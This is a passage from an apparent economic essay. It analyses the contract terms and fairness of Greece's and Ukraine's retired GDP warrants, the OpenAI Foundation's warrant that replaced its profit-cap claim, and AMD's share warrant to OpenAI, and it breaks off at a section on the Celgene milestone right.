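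The trial had no active defendant because the contract normally allowed only the trustee, Wilmington Trust, to take Greece to court. Greece sued first, asking the court to declare the purchase valid, and gave the trustee €1.25 million towards its costs. The trustee filed a defence in August 2025. Greece then declined to fund any more of the trustee's costs in advance, and the trustee stopped taking part before a hearing in October.

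An issuer that pays for its opponent's lawyers can weaken the opponent by stopping, but these holders had other options. The court had invited any of them to join the case, and none did. Under the trust deed, holders of 25% of the warrants could direct the trustee to enforce their rights if they covered its costs, and the group held well over 25%. If the call price had doubled, a group with 40% of the warrants would have gained about €63 million on the full notional, many times what the trustee had received for its defence. The holders instead sent the court a long letter, which suggests that they did not rate their chances highly.

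In that letter, they raised the possibility of bad faith and obvious error. The trustee had alleged neither, so Bright could not have found either proved. Bright nevertheless added that the evidence showed Greece had done nothing wrong. Greek Reporter noted that the investors could still appeal. No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. An appeal would be awkward to bring because the only defendant had withdrawn and the holders had declined to become parties.

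### What a call right does to a claim on a boom

A call at the market price can hurt holders even though it pays them what another investor would have paid, because the issuer decides when to use it. A finance ministry sees tax receipts and its own forecasts before investors do, so it can buy the warrants only when it thinks the market undervalues them. Over time, holders lose the warrants that were worth more than their price and keep the others.

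An average over past prices adds a second problem, which would be serious if AI progress came in jumps. Suppose a warrant pays €100 after explosive growth, and its price is €1 because investors see a 1% chance of that. A breakthrough then raises the chance to 50%, and the price jumps to €50. Three trading days later, the 30-day average is only €5.90:

(27 × €1 + 3 × €50) ÷ 30 = €5.90

Under Greece's pricing rule, the issuer could give notice that day and pay €5.90 for a claim worth €50. Investors would expect this, so the price might never reach €50. The cap made this danger small for holders of the Greek warrants, but it would be large for a claim designed to pay out in a boom.

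The simplest protection is to leave out the call right. A contract could also require the issuer to pay former holders whatever their warrants would have earned in, say, the ten years after a buyback. The issuer could still retire old warrants, but it would gain nothing from buying them just before a boom.

### Ukraine's warrants after the cap expired

Ukraine issued its warrants in 2015, in a debt restructuring that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea and the fighting in Donbas. The terms are in the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Announces Exchange Offer and Consent Solicitation for Existing GDP-Linked Securities*. A payment fell due if real growth exceeded 3% and nominal GDP was above $125.4 billion. For growth above 4%, the formula was:

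payment as a share of GDP = 15% × 1% + 40% × (growth − 4%)

At 5% growth, for example, the payment is 0.55% of GDP, made up of 0.15% for the growth between 3% and 4% and 0.40% for the growth above 4%. The yearly limit of 1% of GDP no longer applied after the 2025 test date.

The table shows what Ukraine would owe for one year of growth with and without the limit. It assumes that GDP was $200 billion the year before, that prices do not change, and that the percentages apply to GDP in the year of growth.

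| Growth in one year | Payment as a share of GDP, no limit | Payment, no limit | Payment with a limit of 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | 2.55% | $5.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 30% | 10.55% | $27.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 100% | 38.55% | $154.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

In the year of 30% growth, holders of warrants with a notional of $2.6 billion would receive more than ten times that amount, which is almost half of the $60 billion of extra output. A government that collected 40% of GDP in taxes would pay them a quarter of its revenue. If the economy kept growing at 30%, the government would owe them more than a tenth of the country's output every year until the warrants expired. Argentina capped the total payments on its warrants and Greece capped the yearly payments, so Ukraine's warrants came much closer to being a real claim on explosive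 growth.

The payments might have been smaller than the table suggests. Ukraine's economy grew by 5.2% in 2023, when its GDP was roughly $180 billion. The formula gives about $1.1 billion for that year, but the ministry put the holders' claim at $643 million, so some other limit or adjustment must have reduced the payment. If the same proportional reduction applied to the year of 30% growth, Ukraine would still owe about $16 billion.

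The formula also had a flaw unrelated to AI. It compared output only with the previous year's, so it counted recovery from a disaster as new prosperity. The finance minister, Sergii Marchenko, said the Russian invasion had shrunk the economy by nearly 30% in 2022. After 5.2% growth in 2023, output was still about a quarter below its pre-invasion level, yet Ukraine owed its warrant holders money.

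An economy that loses 30% of its output needs almost four years of 10% growth to recover. Ukraine would have owed 2.55% of GDP for each of those years. Argentina's warrants required GDP to be above a rising path as well as growing quickly, which prevents most payments for recovering lost output. Ukraine's only test of the level of GDP was a fixed dollar threshold, which inflation made easier to pass.

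This weakens the argument that contingent claims are cheap to issue because the issuer pays only when it is rich. During reconstruction, Ukraine would have been growing fast while still poor, and each dollar would have mattered more to it than usual. Marchenko warned that the warrants could cost billions of dollars that the country needed for defence, rebuilding and public services.

### The exchange of December 2025

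Ukraine had suspended payments on the warrants, so it did not pay the $643 million. It held three rounds of talks with a committee of large holders, and at the start of December 2025 it offered to exchange the warrants for new bonds and some cash. The exchange was complete by 24 December.

The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* reports that 99.06% of investors supported the deal. Ukraine cancelled warrants with a notional of $2.635 billion and issued $3.498 billion of "C Notes" due in 2032, and $16.9 million each of two "B Notes" due in 2030 and 2034. The exchange also ended the claim for 2023, so about $2.9 billion of the new bonds' face amount compensated holders for any payments the warrants might have made for later years.

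The ministry estimated that the warrants could have cost Ukraine between $6 billion and $20 billion from 2025 to 2041, depending on growth. Comparing the new bonds with those totals would overstate Ukraine's discount, because most of the payments would have come many years later. If the payments were spread evenly over 17 years and investors required a 12% return, they would be worth between $2.5 billion and $8.4 billion today. The new bonds' face amount is near the low end of that range. Their market value was probably even lower, because Ukraine was at war and had recently stopped paying some of its debts.

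The ministry's range also seems to leave out anything like explosive growth. In the table's example, a single year of 30% growth would cost more than the top of the range. Perhaps the ministry considered such growth too unlikely to model, which would be reasonable for a budget forecast. As a result, the published figures don't show whether the holders received anything for giving up their claim to payments from such growth.

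### How a vote can end everyone's claim

Ukraine needed a way to deal with holders who refused the offer. If the other 0.94% had kept their warrants, with a notional of $24.9 million, their share of the payment in the 30% year would have been about $259 million. Each holder could therefore hope that everyone else would accept and make Ukraine solvent enough to pay the few remaining warrants. If many holders had reasoned this way, the exchange would have failed.

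A collective vote prevents this by binding the minority. Ukraine combined its offer with a vote on the warrants' terms, and 75% approval was enough to end all of them, including those of holders who voted against the deal or ignored it.

The minority also received bonds. The published totals fit exactly if, per $100 of notional, supporters got $134 of C Notes and the remaining holders got $68 of each of the two B Notes, or $136 in all. The B and C Notes may differ in value, so the higher total does not show that refusing paid better.

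The 99% vote overstates how much the holders liked the deal. Once 75% approval seemed certain, nobody could keep a warrant by voting no. The suspension of payments also put pressure on holders, because rejecting the deal meant keeping a claim on a government that was not paying. Some holders may also have had a conflict of interest. An investor who owned a few warrants and many ordinary Ukrainian bonds could gain from giving up the warrants cheaply, because that would make the bonds safer.

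An issuer can sometimes add such a vote after selling the securities. Before the 2012 exchange, the Greek Ministry of Finance announced a bill to add collective voting to bonds investors already held. Parliament could do this because the bonds were under Greek law. The GDP warrants issued in the exchange were under English law, so parliament could not have rewritten them in the same way. The choice of law can therefore matter as much as the payout formula for a claim that may last decades.

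### Whether the exits were fair

Ukraine gave its warrant holders more than 500 times as much per unit of notional as Greece did, mostly because its warrants could pay far more. Greece's could pay at most 1% of notional a year, while Ukraine's could pay more than the whole notional in a good year. Ukraine also needed the consent of most holders, who could ask for a share of what it would save, while Greece could retire its warrants without anyone's consent.

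The case for Greece is that it did what the contract allowed. The offering documents had included the call right and the pricing formula since 2012, so anyone who bought a warrant later could take both into account. Greece paid roughly what other buyers were paying and then asked a court to check the price. Bright reasoned that investors had accepted the formula by investing. That argument is less convincing for any original bondholders who opposed the 2012 exchange and received warrants because a majority voted for it, but many of them had probably sold by 2025.

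Ukraine broke its payment schedule before it retired its warrants, so its exit depended less on the contract. But the holders received bonds with a face amount larger than the warrants' notional, and almost all of them agreed to the exchange. A contract that paid investors for the rebuilding of bombed power stations would also have been hard to defend. Ukraine could have solved that problem by adding a test of the level of GDP, so that investors would still be paid if the country became prosperous. It instead removed the whole claim, which was simpler and gave its lenders more certainty.

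Neither group of former holders has any claim left under the warrants. If Ukraine's economy grows by 30% in 2035, the former holders of its warrants will receive nothing. Professional investors can easily accept this, because they can put the money from a buyback or from selling the new bonds into something else that would do well in a boom, such as shares in AI companies.

The same exits would be much less fair to people who held a claim as insurance against losing their wages to AI. In the earlier example with a risk aversion of 2, if investors who expect to become rich set the market price, a wage earner would get $0.10 in a buyback at that price for protection worth $40. A claim meant for wage earners would need terms that prevent the issuer from buying it back at the market price and a majority of investors from voting to retire it.

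## OpenAI: from a cap on investors' profits to a warrant for the Foundation

Greece and Ukraine retired their contingent claims without issuing similar ones, whereas OpenAI replaced one with another. From 2019, its nonprofit parent had a right to all profit above a cap on investors' returns. In October 2025, the nonprofit exchanged that right for ordinary shares and a warrant. OpenAI has published too little about either claim for outsiders to work out whether this was a good trade.

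### How the cap worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

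Suppose an early investor put in $10 million, which made the cap $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $4 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $3 billion. The nonprofit would thus receive 100% of the investor's share above the cap, whereas Argentina's warrants paid at most 5% of excess output and the top bracket of the Windfall Clause is 50%.

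The nonprofit therefore had a very large claim on OpenAI's profits if the company was extremely successful, but few other assets. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, puts the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, based on a 2023 press report. OpenAI's tax return for 2024 lists net assets of $14 million for the nonprofit.

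The claim also had a serious weakness, because OpenAI could change the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increase applied to the whole multiple, the first investors' cap would reach about 250 times their money by 2030 and 1,540 times by 2040. The investor in the example could then keep up to $15.4 billion, so the nonprofit would get nothing from a $4 billion profit in 2040. An investment worth less than the cap would have to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it. OpenAI has never published the caps for its later investors or the exact rule for raising them.

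### Shares and a warrant instead

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a company that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, it confirmed that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. Press reports put the nonprofit's planned stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculated as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

The final deal was better for the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated with OpenAI for almost a year. Under the deal announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the business, now called OpenAI Group. The Foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own ordinary shares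 with no cap on profits.

OpenAI describes the Foundation's warrant as a right to buy more shares at a set price when the warrant expires after 15 years. The further the share price is above the set price, the more shares the Foundation receives. This suggests "net settlement", in which the holder pays no cash and the company keeps back enough shares to cover the price. The formula would then be:

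part of the warrant's shares received = 1 − (set price ÷ share price at expiry)

If the set price is ten times the 2025 share price, the Foundation gets 9% of the warrant's shares when the share price has risen elevenfold, half at twentyfold and three quarters at fortyfold. It would get almost nothing if the share price only just passed the trigger. OpenAI's promise of "significant additional equity" after a more than tenfold rise is therefore misleading unless the share price goes well past the trigger or the set price is lower than it seems.

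A gradual payout has an advantage over Argentina's all-or-nothing growth condition. If the OpenAI warrant works as described, a small difference in the share price near the trigger would change the payout only slightly, so neither side would gain much from disputing the price.

### The missing terms

The table lists the main terms that OpenAI has left out or described only vaguely.

| Term | What OpenAI has said | Why it matters |
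|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | "Significant" additional equity | The size of the whole claim depends on it |
| Exercise price | A "set price", apparently ten times the 2025 share price | A lower price would make the warrant much more valuable |
| Test date | Expiry after 15 years, so probably October 2040 | A boom that ended in 2038 or began in 2042 might bring the Foundation nothing |
| Source of the share price | Nothing | A private company has no daily market price |
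| Dividends, share splits and spin-offs | Nothing | All of these can lower the share price without making shareholders poorer |
| Sale or merger | Nothing | OpenAI's shares may no longer exist in 2040 |

The last two rows could matter as much as the number of shares. Suppose OpenAI pays large dividends, and its share price therefore rises only ninefold by 2040 instead of twelvefold. Shareholders do just as well, but the Foundation's warrant expires worthless unless the contract lowers the set price to allow for dividends. Warrants usually adjust for share splits and often for unusually large dividends, but not always for regular ones.

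A sale of OpenAI could be worse. If another company bought it in 2032 at six times the 2025 share price, the warrant would still have eight years to run, and an investor would pay a lot for it. But some contracts give the holder only the amount by which the purchase price exceeds the set price, so in this case the Foundation would get nothing. Others require the buyer to take over the warrant or pay its full market value.

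Not For Private Gain's September 2026 update points out that OpenAI has not explained whether the proposed gift of shares to the US government would consist of new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If OpenAI created new shares equal to 5% of the existing ones and gave them away, each existing share would lose nearly 5% of its value.

In *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analysis for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) notes that investors also cannot estimate how much the warrant might dilute their shares, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026. OpenAI later postponed its stock market listing and had not published a version with the warrant's terms by early December. Rolfes expected OpenAI to omit the share count even from the published prospectus. That would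 be surprising, since US rules normally require a company going public to state how many shares its outstanding warrants cover.

### What $26.8 billion might mean

The only public figure for the warrant's value seems to come from the Foundation's tax return for 2025, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article at length. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and "rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares". The total of $167 billion made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

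These rights are almost certainly the warrant. The word "warrant" does not appear in the extract, but the Times reported that the 26% stake excludes the rights, and OpenAI likewise describes the warrant as additional to the stake. OpenAI has announced no other such right for the Foundation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, describes the holdings as equity and warrants, though its writer may have drawn the same conclusion.

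The $26.8 billion could be the value of the warrant itself or the current price of all the shares it covers. The first is more likely, because the return adds the figure to the equity to get the Foundation's total assets. If the second is right, the warrant covers about 5% of the company and is worth much less than $26.8 billion, since it may never pay.

On that reading, the option formula used earlier gives a rough estimate of how many shares the warrant covers, assuming a set price of ten times the share price at the end of 2025, a 4% interest rate and no dividends. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole company was worth $539 billion.

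| Volatility | Value of a right to buy one share | Shares the warrant would cover, as a part of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 of a share | 24% |
| 50% | 0.36 of a share | 14% |
| 60% | 0.51 of a share | 10% |

At 30% volatility, the warrant would have to cover about 65% of the company, which is implausible. The Foundation's valuer therefore probably assumed volatility of at least 40%, or the warrant has terms that OpenAI has not described. A warrant covering 14% of the company would justify the word "significant". But the range of possible sizes is too wide to infer the missing share count from the $26.8 billion.

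OpenAI's own accounts may show what the Foundation's warrant is worth. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on leaked audited accounts that include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". The liability may be the Foundation's warrant, but Zitron does not identify it, and the figure does not separate it from the convertible interests. Notes to audited accounts normally explain the assumptions behind such valuations, so publishing OpenAI's notes would settle much of the uncertainty.

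### A tenfold share price is not a tenfold valuation

The warrant depends on the price of one share, while news reports usually give the value of the whole company. The two move differently when a company sells new shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $5 each and sells 100 more at the same price. Its value doubles from $500 to $1,000 because it has $500 of new cash, but each share is still worth $5. A company could in principle become ten times as valuable this way without its share price rising.

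OpenAI has sold many new shares since the recapitalisation. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. In November it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The round had grown to $15 billion within a week, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The last two columns below are estimates that assume OpenAI issued no other shares, the Foundation bought and sold none, and the November valuation also includes the new money.

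| Date | Company valuation | Share price (October 2025 = 1) | Foundation's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 1.0 | 26% |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 1.5 | 22% |
| November 2026 | $1,250 billion | 2.1 | 22% |

The company's value has risen two and a half times, but its share price has only slightly more than doubled. The true rise in the share price is probably a little smaller, because OpenAI also gives shares to employees. The estimates agree fairly well with Not For Private Gain, which valued the Foundation's equity at close to $200 billion in September, while the March row implies $190 billion.

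For its share price to rise tenfold, OpenAI would have to be worth about $5.9 trillion even if it never issued another share, and about $8.9 trillion if it increased the number of shares by 3% a year until October 2040. A valuation of $5 trillion, ten times the 2025 valuation, would therefore be too low for the warrant to pay.

The trigger is still much easier to reach than when the Foundation received the warrant. The share price then had to rise by 16.6% a year, but from the November price, slightly less than 12% a year would be enough. If the trigger is a fixed number of dollars, as OpenAI's description suggests, inflation also makes it easier to reach. At 3% inflation, a tenfold rise over 15 years is only a 6.4-fold rise in purchasing power. Assuming 50% volatility, the warrant would now be worth roughly $70 billion under the option formula.

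But the November price may not last. 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI first hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but reduced its plans after AI shares fell sharply.

### Did the nonprofit give up too much?

Critics think the nonprofit sold its most valuable asset too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits. According to Transformer, he thinks a sale at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, told a court in 2026 that the for-profit company had taken "the super majority of the value", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney,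 grilled on AI profits*.

Not For Private Gain was more cautious. It would consider the deal good if, under the financial projections OpenAI gave investors, the stake and the warrant together were worth about as much as the old claim. It thought this unlikely but could not check without the details of the warrant and the old caps.

The answer depends mostly on the total of all the caps, which OpenAI has not published. The table compares the old and new arrangements in 2040, using an invented total of $1 trillion. The third column assumes the caps rose by 20% a year for 15 years. The last column assumes the warrant covers 14% of the company, its set price is ten times the 2025 price, and OpenAI issues no other new shares. The figures for the old claim exclude the nonprofit's ordinary stake of about 2%.

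| Company's value in 2040 | Old claim, caps fixed at $1 trillion | Old claim, caps grown to $15.4 trillion | New shares and warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0 | $0.3 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $0 | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $6.6 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $34.6 trillion | $17.1 trillion |

If the caps were fixed, the critics are right about the upside, because the old claim pays more than the new package once the company is worth about $1.4 trillion, and almost three times as much at $20 trillion. If the caps had kept rising, the new package would pay more until the company was worth over $20 trillion. In that case, the nonprofit had already lost most of its upside before the recapitalisation. Either way, it lost the most in the outcome the cap was meant for, in which AI makes one company richer than any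 company has ever been.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that the old claim was a large share of a company that might never have become so valuable. Uncapped shares are easier to sell to investors, and SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that removing the caps could help OpenAI pay its fast-growing computing costs. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

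This reply is persuasive for ordinary success, but it has to assume much more in the extreme outcomes. With fixed caps, the old claim would have paid $4 trillion if the company reached $5 trillion. For the new package to pay as much, the company would have to reach about $12.7 trillion, so the restructuring would have to make OpenAI two and a half times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. An investor would find that hard to believe of most changes to a company's legal structure, but it is less far-fetched for OpenAI, which has raised more than $130 billion since the caps were removed and might have fallen behind its competitors without that money.

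The other defence concerns timing. Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, wrote that the Foundation now has a way to get major resources before AGI arrives. Under the old arrangement, it might have received trillions of dollars after AI had transformed the economy, but very little beforehand, when money could still pay for AI safety research. This is a strong argument for giving the nonprofit some ordinary shares, and Not For Private Gain accepts that earlier spending is a real benefit. But the nonprofit could have received shares and still kept part of its claim on extreme profits.

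The Foundation has also spent slowly. It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and made its first full-time hires in March 2026. That month it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1% of its assets. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, but this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. By December, it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网.

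### What the warrant rewards

The Foundation controls the company and appoints the committee that can delay its AI models for safety reasons. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that a warrant with a 15-year limit could encourage the Foundation to favour speed where caution would be better for the public. The strength of this incentive depends on the missing terms. If only the price at expiry counts, releasing a model in 2028 instead of 2027 would hardly affect the payout. If the Foundation can collect as soon as the price reaches the trigger, it has more reason to hurry.

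Any warrant also rewards gambling. Suppose the company can choose between a safe plan that makes its shares worth nine times their 2025 price in 2040 and a gamble that is equally likely to make them worthless or worth eighteen times that price. Under both plans, an ordinary share is worth nine times its 2025 price on average. The warrant pays nothing under the safe plan, but under the gamble it has a 50% chance of gaining eight times the 2025 price on each share it covers.

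The old claim was worse in this respect, because it paid only after investors had reached their caps and the nonprofit owned little else that could lose value. Ordinary shares made up 84% of the Foundation's holdings in the company at the end of 2025, so it would now lose a lot if a gamble failed. The recapitalisation probably made the nonprofit more cautious about financial risk, though it also gave the nonprofit a much larger interest in ordinary commercial success.

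There is also a legal safeguard in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, which requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. That is some evidence that it acts independently, though OpenAI has not said which releases it delayed or why.

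### Who could enforce the warrant

If OpenAI Group refused to hand over the shares in 2040, the Foundation could sue it. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors and can replace them. No holder of a GDP warrant ever had comparable power over a finance ministry. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. Kolter was the only exception when the recapitalisation closed. OpenAI had to have a second director serving only on the Foundation's board within a year, but a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that it had not named anyone. The two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards.

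The two boards could agree to weaken the warrant before it paid. This is probably a bigger danger than open refusal, because a company that ignored a signed contract with its own charity would face terrible publicity and a lawsuit it would likely lose. New investors might ask for the change because they disliked the possible dilution, or a buyer might want the warrant cancelled before a merger. Almost the same people would be negotiating for both sides. The cap on investors' profits was also removed by agreement, without a breach of contract.

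Other shareholders might add to the pressure. According to Not For Private Gain, they can remove company directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the warrant were about to transfer $1 trillion of shares to the Foundation, they would have a strong reason to prefer directors who favoured a compromise.

The attorneys general are the most important outside check. Because the warrant belongs to a charity, they can go to court if the Foundation's directors give it away or fail to enforce it. The California memorandum confirms that the directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and it sends disputes under the memorandum to a court in San Francisco.

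However, the memorandum never mentions the warrant. The Foundation must give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its special voting rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It would therefore normally have to give notice of a sale of OpenAI, but not of an agreement to cancel the warrant or raise its set price. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, but the office would have to know to ask about such an agreement.

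The Attorney General also did not publish an independent judgment that the deal was fair. The decision not to object relied on OpenAI's statement that the recapitalisation was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI says independent financial advisers assisted the Foundation's board, but it has not released their analysis. The Attorney General could reconsider if the information OpenAI supplied turned out to be wrong, because the promise not to object depends on its accuracy.

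Members of the public generally cannot sue over a charity's assets, even when the charity exists for their benefit. Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit origins, but the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to INDmoney's *OpenAI Confidentially Files For IPO* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the nonprofit received fair value.

An independent trustee would make the warrant easier to enforce, as long as the company could not replace or defund the trustee. The Foundation could also leave every decision about the warrant to directors who have no seat on the company's board, and give them their own lawyers. A simpler step would be to include warrant changes in the California notice list. The Attorney General would then have three weeks to object before the Foundation gave up a claim that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

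## Two company contracts: AMD's warrant to OpenAI and the Celgene milestone right

OpenAI has published little about the warrant it gave its Foundation, but it holds another warrant whose text is mostly public. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a chip designer that competes with Nvidia, issued that warrant in October 2025 as part of a deal to sell OpenAI up to six gigawatts of AI chips, measured by the electricity they use. OpenAI could receive AMD shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and both companies have good reasons to keep the deal going.

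A contract from the 2019 takeover of the drug company Celgene turned out much worse for its holders. Celgene's former shareholders were to receive more than $6 billion if US regulators approved three drugs on time. One approval came five weeks late, and the holders have been in court since 2021.

### The terms of AMD's warrant

The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for $0.01 each. All 160 million would cost only $1.6 million, so the warrant is effectively a conditional gift of shares. AMD had 1.63 billion shares outstanding in April (AMD, 2026), so buying the full amount would give OpenAI almost 9% of the company. The main terms come from AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), which announced the deal.

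| Term | AMD's warrant |
|---|---|
| First step | Some shares vest (OpenAI earns a right to them) after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of MI450 chips |
| Last step | The final shares vest only if OpenAI has bought six gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600 |
| Further conditions | OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can collect vested shares |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030, or earlier if AMD ends the supply contract for cause |
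| Transfer | OpenAI needs AMD's consent to pass the warrant to anyone outside its own corporate group, with one narrow exception |
| Amendment | Both companies must agree in writing to any change that would harm OpenAI |
| Law | Delaware, without a jury |

AMD removed the full vesting schedule from the public version, so outsiders do not know how many shares each step releases or what the lower price targets are. AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the deal, so the last target required a 3.6-fold rise in five years. A boom in AI chips could cause that rise without explosive economic growth. The price was already around $540 by early November 2026 (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). Later that month, Scott (2026) valued the 160 million shares at $72.6 billion, or about $454 each.

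Several clauses protect OpenAI if AMD changes its shares. If AMD splits each share into two, the warrant covers twice as many. If AMD pays a dividend, the number of shares increases by this formula:

new number = old number × share price ÷ (share price − dividend per share)

For example, a special dividend of $100 on a $500 share would increase the warrant from 160 million shares to 200 million. The same formula applies if AMD gives its shareholders a subsidiary instead of cash, but AMD's board then decides what the subsidiary is worth and must do so in good faith.

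The public text gives OpenAI less protection in a takeover. AMD must give notice of a merger, the warrant binds AMD's successors, and AMD may not use a merger to avoid its obligations, but no published clause makes the remaining shares vest early. If a buyer acquired AMD for $500 a share in cash in 2028, AMD's shares would stop trading and could not reach $600. OpenAI would have to rely on the unpublished schedule or argue that the buyer owed it something equivalent.

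### What has vested so far

Probably none of the shares had vested by late 2026. In July, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that AMD would start shipping its new Helios servers by the end of the third quarter. AMD's results for that quarter included a $1.097 billion charge for the warrants it had given OpenAI and Meta, because deliveries were starting. But this is an accounting cost, which rises with AMD's share price. Colliander reports that existing shareholders will be diluted only when the customers meet the delivery and commercial conditions, and that AMD expects to say more about the timing in 2027.

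The sales figures also make it unlikely that AMD had delivered a full gigawatt by the end of September. Meta's deal covers six gigawatts and up to $60 billion of chips, which suggests a price of very roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. AMD's data-centre division had sales of $8.5 billion to all customers in the quarter.

Purchases by approved third parties count as well as OpenAI's own. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported in November that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD computing capacity. If TensorWave is an approved purchaser, the deal could provide almost half of the first gigawatt.

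### Why both sides have reason to perform

AMD gets orders from a prominent customer, and OpenAI gets AMD shares as well as the chips it needs. Only the first gigawatt was a binding commitment. If OpenAI declines to buy more, it loses the shares tied to those purchases. OpenAI says the warrant was meant to "further align strategic interests", and the two companies agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

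The discount could exceed the price of the chips. If a gigawatt of chips costs $10 billion and each gigawatt releases a sixth of the shares, then at $454 a share OpenAI would receive shares worth $12.1 billion. It could sell them to pay for the next gigawatt.

AMD's owners might still gain from the deal. At $600 a share, their existing shares would be worth about $980 billion, compared with $270 billion before the deal. Giving up 9% of the company would be worthwhile if OpenAI's orders had caused much of that rise, but an expensive mistake if AMD could have sold the same chips anyway. The analyst Bob O'Donnell, whom Colliander quotes from a Reuters report, thinks the incentives helped with some sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

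The warrant also costs AMD little if the AI boom ends. OpenAI would probably buy fewer chips and AMD's share price would fall, so the purchase and price conditions would tend to go unmet at the same time.

Because OpenAI receives AMD shares in exchange for buying chips, AMD would risk losing orders for five more gigawatts if it refused to hand over the first shares. Holders of GDP warrants had no such protection. Argentina's creditors had already given up their old bonds when their payments fell due, so Argentina kept the benefits of the bond exchange even though it refused to pay.

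This protection weakens towards the end. After OpenAI has bought the sixth gigawatt, AMD has received all the sales the warrant was meant to encourage, but it may still owe the last shares. At $600 a share, a sixth of the warrant's shares would be worth $16 billion. On the rough figures above, AMD's owners would be better off without the last $10 billion sale. AMD would probably still honor the contract, since breaking it would invite a lawsuit and alarm its other customers, but OpenAI would depend more on the courts than it does now.

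In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a warrant on nearly the same terms as OpenAI's, as an extract published by Boardroom Alpha shows. The chip companies Cerebras and Marvell have given similar warrants to OpenAI and Google.

SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary that builds power plants and data centres, used warrants to attract OpenAI as a tenant. It issued the warrants, worth an estimated $5.5 billion, before a planned stock market listing, according to The News International's *OpenAI receives $5.5B in SB Energy warrants ahead of SoftBank IPO* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. SB Energy was reportedly considering a valuation of more than $50 billion, so the warrants could be worth about a tenth of the company.

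Having a tenant as famous as OpenAI makes it easier for SB Energy to sell shares while its data centres are unfinished, so it may get much of the benefit before OpenAI has paid much rent. SB Energy would be as well protected as AMD only if OpenAI had to rent the space before it could receive its shares.

### The Celgene right

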